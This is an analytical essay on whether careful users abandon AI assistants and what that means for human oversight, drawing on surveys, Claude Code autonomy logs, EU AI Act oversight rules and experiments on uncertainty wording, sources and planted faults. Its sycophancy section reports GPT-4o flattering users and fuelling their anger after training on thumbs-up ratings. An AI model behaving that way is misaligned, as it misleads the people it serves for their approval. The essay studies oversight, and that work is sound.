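Heavy users switch tools more often than light users. This fits Hirschman's model if heavy users also know a tool's faults best, but they may not, since someone can use an assistant all day without checking its output.

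A critical user who switches assistants sends her reports to the new vendor instead of the old one. Recon Analytics asked switchers to rank their reasons, and 29% of those who moved to Claude ranked better answers first, compared with 17% of those who moved to ChatGPT and 19% of those who moved to Gemini. If people who care most about quality also check most carefully, this sorting would strengthen the checking of some products and weaken that of others, leaving firms that bought the less-checked products worse off. The effect on the total amount of checking is unclear.

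People who give up AI altogether may be quite different from those who switch. In Recon Analytics' August survey, 30.9% of the lightest users said news about data centres had made them cut back or stop, compared with 16.8% of the heaviest. These answers were unreliable, and objecting to data centres does not show whether someone can spot a wrong date. But the answers do not suggest that the most experienced users give up AI first.

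Many people also stop using an AI assistant for reasons unrelated to how critical they are. When a British medical practice ends its trial of an AI scribe, all its doctors lose access, whether they are careful or careless. In the reviewer example, departures like these would leave c unchanged, so the firm would catch the same share of faults if the remaining reviewers had time for the extra work.

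### How critical the remaining users are

Daily users in Stack Overflow's survey had a more favourable view of AI than other respondents, though people who like a tool may still check its work. According to Stack Overflow, 93% said they needed to see sources to trust an AI's answer. Only 16% said they were visiting the site more often to check where AI answers came from, a smaller share than the year before. People can check answers in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the other 84% accept whatever they read. It does suggest that more people want sources than look them up, at least on Stack Overflow.

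*Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of 2,037 working Americans by the software vendor WalkMe. Of those surveyed, 90% felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. Half had spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, takes these results as a sign of overconfidence.

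The numbers are also consistent with other interpretations. People who say AI rarely works the first time have evidently noticed some of its failures, and they may be confident that they can get a good answer on the third attempt. The survey measured how people felt about using AI, not whether they caught its errors. It also found that the share of workers who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. If those answers are honest, more people now know when they are reading AI-written work, which could help reviewers.

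Cawley (2026), in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, reports that barely any workers verify AI output. Programmers may be an exception, since most respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* ran AI-written code to test it. These surveys don't compare people who kept using AI with people who stopped, so even a very low rate of checking would not show that careful users had left, because there may never have been many of them.

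### What experienced users of agents do

Some of the best evidence against the argument comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses logs from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

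Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. The higher rate suggests that experienced users had not simply become less vigilant. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise, first approving every step and later letting the agent run while they watch for trouble.

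The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data more sceptically, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let the agent carry on in 91% of turns. The increase doesn't show that experienced users check more in total, because someone who approves each action by hand has a chance to catch a fault every time without interrupting.

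Not every interruption means that someone caught a fault. In a sample of 500,000, 32% provided missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, people had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the mix is the same at every level of experience, interruptions for context or corrections rose with experience from 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. That is encouraging, but there is no count of the faults people missed, so nobody can calculate a catch rate. Claude itself classified the reasons for the interruptions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic from inspecting the underlying conversations by hand.

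The comparison also has a selection problem, because only people who keep using Claude Code reach 750 sessions. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically, 80 always approve by hand, and nobody changes. If 50 of the cautious users quit, the share who approve automatically doubles from 20% to 40%. Interruptions would also rise if the people who approve automatically interrupt more. If they stopped the agent in 21% of turns and the cautious users did so in 1%, the average would go from 5% to 9%. Departures alone could therefore produce both of Anthropic's trends. That gap is implausibly wide, so some people probably did change their habits, but finding out how many would require following the same accounts over time.

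Less checking may also be reasonable if the agent has improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent made half as many mistakes, staff could have stepped in less often without missing more of them.

Anthropic also examined agents that its customers build on its models, and found some human involvement in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex. This drop is partly unavoidable, because people can hardly approve every step of a task with hundreds of steps. Agents can make up for some of it by asking questions, and Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent can only ask about things it registers as uncertain, so the confident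 errors in the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues would not have prompted a question.

These logs cover only Anthropic's products, and nearly half of customers' agent activity was software engineering. They cast doubt on the idea that people who stay with a tool generally stop supervising it, but they don't show what a recruiter or a loan officer does after a year with an AI system. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that people can safely give its agents more freedom.

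### How ratings can steer training

Companies also train their models on user ratings, so a change in who gives them could change the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ratings contributed to one failure. In the last stage of training, a model writes responses, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

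The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. In an earlier account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

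Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The ChatGPT episode shows that approval from ordinary users can be a poor guide to quality. It can't show what happens when critical users leave, because OpenAI doesn't say that any had left. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how their departure could make approval a worse guide. A model can give either a correct answer that the user won't like or an agreeable answer that is wrong, and the table shows how many people would press thumbs-up for each.

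| Who gives the rating | Correct but unwelcome | Agreeable but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critical users | 80% | 30% |
| Uncritical users | 50% | 70% |
| All users, 40% of them critical | 62% | 54% |
| All users, 25% of them critical | 57.5% | 60% |

Training on these ratings would favour the correct answer with the original mix of users, but would favour the wrong one after half the critical users have left, even though nobody has changed how they rate. This reversal happens when the share of critical users falls below about 29%. Critical users might like the retrained model even less and leave faster, which would tilt the ratings further towards the wrong answer.

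Where feedback comes from ratings, critical users can be outvoted even if none of them leave, much as OpenAI's expert testers were, because each thumbs-down is averaged with everyone else's ratings. Reviews are less vulnerable in this respect, since one reviewer can catch a wrong date whatever her colleagues think of the document. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, considers any use of thumbs-up data in training risky and thinks people don't yet understand all the ways it can go wrong.

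The example leaves out OpenAI's other sources of information. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and began restoring the old model on Monday. So the same users whose ratings had helped cause the problem may also have helped reveal it. But a model that suddenly flatters everyone is easy to notice. If critical users left over a year and the model became slightly more agreeable with each update, the feedback might not look alarming in any one week.

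### What EU law asks of human overseers

For some uses of AI, the European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers high-risk systems and requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able, as appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
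- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Employers and other organizations that use these systems also have a duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

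The European Commission's *AI Act* gives scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who can get a loan and assisting in surgery as examples of high-risk uses, but not summarizing supplier contracts. The rules are therefore more relevant to a recruiter than to the company lawyer, and a recruiter can't stop using the software as a customer can. If her employer has assigned her to oversee it, she can ask for other work, resign or approve everything without reading it. Approving everything is the hardest to detect, because the log will still show a human decision on every application.

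Article 14 lets a critical overseer reject an output and requires the provider to give her the means to understand and stop the system. But it sets no minimum share of faults that overseers must catch. The firm in the reviewer example could train its sixty uncritical reviewers, warn them about automation bias, give them authority to override the assistant, and still miss 80 of every 100 faults. A court might decide that these reviewers lacked the necessary competence, but only if someone had measured how many faults they missed.

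Article 14 adds a stricter rule for certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing, border and asylum uses. How much this helps depends on who does the checking. If two uncritical reviewers each catch 20% of false matches and work independently, 64% will get past both, compared with 30% for a single critical reviewer who catches 70%. In practice, the pair could miss more than 64%, because reviewers may take less care when they know a colleague will also check.

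These duties don't apply yet. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates: December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Some systems already on the market will have longer to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

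The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, so companies had no finished standard for human oversight. Until December 2027 at the earliest, the Act's oversight rules do not require an employer whose most critical reviewers leave to replace them with people who check equally well.

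## What keeps critical users involved

An employer that wants the company lawyer to keep checking her AI assistant's work could try to raise her trust in it. That might bring her back to using it, but if she then accepted its summaries without reading them, she still wouldn't be checking its work. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot. People who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Employers therefore need measures that keep people from giving up a helpful tool but don't lead them to accept more of its errors. Most experiments on such measures lasted less than an hour and recorded agreement or trust, not whether people later stopped using the tool.

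### Wording that shows doubt

People could check less and still catch most faults if an assistant's wording showed which answers were likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information reaches users by comparing a model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own answer) with people's confidence in that answer after reading the model's explanation. In the first experiment, 122 people judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, but people's confidence was higher only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

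In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and people's confidence rose as the wording became more certain. In the subset of ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people were better at judging which answers were right. They did not answer more questions correctly themselves, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer. The lawyer is better placed to replace one, since she can read the contract.

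Suppose checking a summary properly takes her 40 minutes, which makes the assistant not worth using by the break-even calculation. Suppose also that the assistant now marks 40 of every 100 summaries as doubtful, including 24 of the 30 faulty ones. If she spends 40 minutes on each marked summary and 5 on each of the others, she averages 19 minutes of checking per summary. If she still catches every fault, a contract takes her an average of 47 minutes instead of 68, and she should keep the assistant. But if her quick checks miss all six unmarked faults, at 300 minutes each, the average rises to 61.4 minutes per contract, and she should stop using it.

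The marks have to be accurate, and current models may not be good enough to mark faults reliably. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. Unmarked faults would then be most common in the hardest contracts.

An assistant that expresses doubt can also put people off. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guidance page for designers, cites an experiment in which 404 people answered eight medical questions. Most participants had help from an AI search engine that was right half the time. People who saw its answers without any expression of doubt got 64% of the questions right. When half its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", people got 73% right, almost as many as those who had no AI (74%). But their willingness to use the engine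 fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal phrases such as "it's unclear, but it seems" did not reduce willingness, though their effect on accuracy was smaller and could have been chance.

On yes-or-no questions, an engine that is right half the time is no better than guessing, so people were right to want it less. The experiment can't show whether the same wording would make people want a good assistant less. The doubt was also unrelated to whether an answer was right, so it probably helped by prompting people to check elsewhere. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users.

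### Sources and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested two other common features, explanations and links to sources. Its 308 participants each answered eight obscure factual questions using an assistant that was sometimes wrong.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the assistant was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
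| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree with the assistant more often, whether it was right or wrong, so they might keep users but would also let more errors through. Sources did better on both counts. They also made people more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, although people clicked on them less than 30% of the time. But sources slowed people down. With sources but no explanation, people spent about 1.4 minutes on a question the assistant got wrong, compared with 0.9 minutes without sources.

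The researchers had looked through the sources and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a careful reader could often see that they contradicted a wrong answer. Invented or irrelevant sources might instead make readers trust a wrong answer more, because some participants found an answer more credible just because it had links. Sources also help less with omissions. A clause number beside the termination date would let the lawyer check the date in seconds, but if the summary leaves out the liability cap, there is no clause number to lead her to it.

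### Admitting errors

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health. Later in the same conversation, the chatbot corrected itself, an expert chatbot corrected it, or a web page did. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally. On a seven-point scale, people rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.6 if it corrected itself and 4.8 if the correction came from elsewhere. Everyone saw an error, so the experiment can't show whether self-correction preserved trust fully or only reduced the loss. The conversation lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers didn't measure whether people came back.

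An assistant can correct only the errors it detects. If it corrected three of its ten errors, a user might check less, assuming it would catch the other seven. The lawyer found the wrong date herself, so any apology would have come after she had done the work.

Research on robots suggests that apologies lose their effect after repeated failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology recovered 44% of the trust lost when a robot failed at delivering materials and 38% when it failed at gathering information. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites studies in which apologies, explanations and promises stopped restoring trust as failures accumulated, and in which a broken promise damaged trust more than a failure that followed a simpler attempt at repair. This is good for oversight, because an apology doesn't make the next summary more accurate. The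 lawyer would gain more from a list of earlier summaries that may contain the same fault.

Some users also plan to change their habits after an error. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of reactions to chatbots' mistakes and apologies, about 15% of responses to a hallucination mentioned using AI differently in future, and 18% expressed a loss of trust. Using AI differently could mean checking its output more, which would be good, or giving up on it.

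### Why flattery fails

Flattery probably keeps people coming back. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering responses raised people's trust in a model and their intention to return to it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, or used no AI. Those with the flattering AI felt more understood by it from the start, and the feeling grew over time. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice.

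In a separate study of 500 people who tried all three styles, 54.6% said they would most like to keep using the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to praise its objectivity. A company that gave everyone the majority's choice could please most users but lose some of the critical ones.

These conversations were about relationships and everyday habits, so a lawyer may react differently to praise for a badly drafted clause. Flattery still appears to make people more willing to return without improving the advice, so a manager who counted only returning users would consider it a success.

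### Letting people adjust the output

Giving people some control over an imperfect tool can also persuade them to use it. In the algorithm aversion experiments, people had to accept all of a model's forecasts or none. Dietvorst and two co-authors later relaxed that rule in a study that asked 288 people to predict students' results on a mathematics test. Participants were told that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people could not change the forecasts, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

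The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. In a second study of 816 people, 47% chose a model they could not adjust, compared with 68% when they could change each forecast by 2 percentiles and 71% when they could change it by 10. Being able to adjust another person's forecasts also raised the share who used them, from 21% to 41%.

A third study tested whether people would keep using a model after seeing errors. Participants made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. More than 80% chose to use the model in some way. In the second round, those who could make limited adjustments to the model's forecasts were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who could adjust them freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment. Because participants chose their own method, some of these differences may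 reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

People were satisfied with a small amount of control, which is worrying for oversight. A change of 2 percentiles can't correct an error of 17, so some people may feel in charge of a system they can barely influence. Limiting adjustments improves accuracy only if the model is usually more accurate than the person, which isn't so when the lawyer can see that a date is wrong. She could already rewrite every word of a summary, and she still stopped using the assistant. Adjustable output is more promising for tools that produce a fixed score, such as a ranking of job applicants, or a rigid format, such as the templates that frustrated staff in the English scribe pilot. The forecasting participants were students and online workers, not professional forecasters, and they had no existing tool to abandon.

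### Deciding before seeing the answer

People may check an assistant's answer more carefully if they have already thought about the question. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after making their own choice, which they could then revise, or after clicking to see it, or after waiting 30 seconds.

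When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion right away followed it in 64% of their answers, compared with 48% under the three slower designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with the slower designs, still well below the 49% reached by people with no AI. The three slower designs did about equally well, so the result doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay.

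Accuracy across all questions rose only from 56% to 57%. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so a 19-point gain on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. The slower designs may therefore have also made people reject some good suggestions. The Army studies in which people answered before seeing the program's verdict hint at the same risk.

The slower designs reduced satisfaction less than one might expect. People rated them as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but both differences could have been due to chance. People who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, which again suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to how well people check its answers. The slower designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped others, at least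 in choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, so they may most benefit people who are already critical.

To decide first, the lawyer would have to read the whole contract, which is the work she wanted to avoid. She could do this for one contract in ten. A contract normally takes her 48 minutes with the assistant, including 20 minutes of checking, which saves her 12 minutes. If every tenth contract takes 75 minutes (60 to read it, 10 to prompt the assistant and 5 to compare), her average rises to 50.7 minutes, and she still saves about nine minutes per contract. She could also regularly measure the assistant's faults, including omissions she might not notice when she starts from its summary.

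### Separating checking from liking the tool

A firm can benefit from its critical users' judgement even if they dislike the assistant. The lawyer could stop giving it her own contracts and still review summaries that colleagues have requested. If the firm assigned reviewers at random from everyone qualified, the choice of reviewers would no longer depend on who enjoys using the assistant. In the reviewer example, the firm would have caught 40 faults a month instead of 32.5 if the critical reviewers who left had stopped using the assistant but kept reviewing.

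Critical reviewers may also reject good work. Suppose they wrongly reject 10% of sound documents, while uncritical reviewers reject none. Keeping the critical share at 40% instead of 25% then catches 7.5 more faults a month but rejects 13.5 more sound documents. If each rejected document takes an hour to redo, this is worthwhile as long as a missed fault creates at least 1.8 hours more work than a caught one. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each of ten documents also needs more than three hours a month, and will probably hurry if managers don't set that time aside.

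This argument is based on arithmetic, not on a trial with AI assistants. Reviewers who never use a tool might also stop recognizing its typical faults.

### Planting known faults

Airports test baggage screeners with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. A firm could similarly put known errors into some of its assistant's documents and count how many the reviewers find. This would solve the problem of the manager who saw reported faults fall from 40 to 20 and could not tell whether the assistant had improved or the careful reviewers had left. Dividing the real faults found by the share of planted faults found gives an estimate of the total:

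real faults ≈ real faults found / share of planted faults found.

If reviewers find 40% of the planted faults, there were about 50 real ones and the assistant has improved, but if they find 20%, there were still about 100. Telling these two cases apart takes many planted faults. With 20, the 95% confidence interval for a result of 40% is about 19% to 64%, and with 100 it is about 30% to 50%. The estimate also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. A false date is easier to plant than a subtly misleading summary of an indemnity, so the planted faults may be easier to find and the firm may think its reviewers are better than they are.

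Planting faults could make reviewers more careful, because they learn immediately what they missed instead of assuming the review succeeded. It could also drive them away if they blame the assistant for the planted faults. If the firm planted 100 faults among documents that already contained 100, a reviewer who attributed them all to the assistant would think it made twice as many mistakes as it did. The firm should reveal each planted fault straight after the review and remove it before the document goes to anyone else. Some reviewers may still resent being tested, especially if managers use the results to punish them.

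The study by Kuang and colleagues gives some indirect support. Their evaluators thought the weaker assistant was more useful for training because they had to think about its suggestions instead of just accepting them. But they found 6.6 problems per recording with it, compared with 8.2 with the better assistant. Planting a few faults in a good assistant's output might keep people alert without reducing the number of problems they find, though the study didn't test this.

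### Asking people why they left

Interviews with people who have stopped using an assistant are cheap and uncover some complaints that would otherwise go unreported. The interviewer should ask which tasks the person gave up, what went wrong, which version they used and what they do instead. Actual examples are more useful than opinions. The firm could use the lawyer's two faulty summaries to work out what to look for in everyone else's, but it couldn't do that with a trust score of 2 out of 5.

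The answers would also show when a change to the assistant can't help. More accurate notes, for example, would not have brought back the British doctors who had lost access to their AI scribes. However, people may misremember why they left, and an employee may give a polite reason if the interviewer chose the tool. Interviews also won't prevent blind reliance unless someone acts on the faults they reveal. If managers use the interviews to press people to return, employees may start opening the assistant without relying on it.

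### Trying again after an update

Testing an assistant again after each major update can correct an outdated judgement of it. The lawyer could run the new version on 20 contracts she has already summarized herself, and decide in advance that at least 16 of its summaries must be usable. An assistant that produces usable summaries 90% of the time would pass this test about 96% of the time, and one that does so 50% of the time would almost never pass. At 70%, an assistant would still pass about a quarter of the time, so a narrow pass is worth checking with a second test.

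The trial takes five hours, at 15 minutes per contract for prompting and comparison. If the new version is 90% reliable and a summary takes 20 minutes to check, using it saves her 24 minutes per contract, and she recovers the five hours after 13 contracts. If checking takes 40 minutes, she saves only 4 minutes per contract and needs 75 contracts to recover the time. A lawyer with two such contracts a month could reasonably skip the trial and ask a colleague for the results.

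The firm should choose the old contracts at random and avoid any it has reported to the vendor, because the vendor may have fixed those faults. Even a perfect score on twenty contracts is far too little evidence to justify using the assistant without checking its work.

Robot research cited by Sen and Lee suggests that such trials could win people back. Apologies and promises did not fully restore trust after repeated failures, but showing people that the system had improved raised trust above its starting level. That much trust may be too high if the improvement is small. Showing the lawyer where the new version fails as well as where it succeeds would reduce that risk, and she would know which clauses she still needs to read herself.
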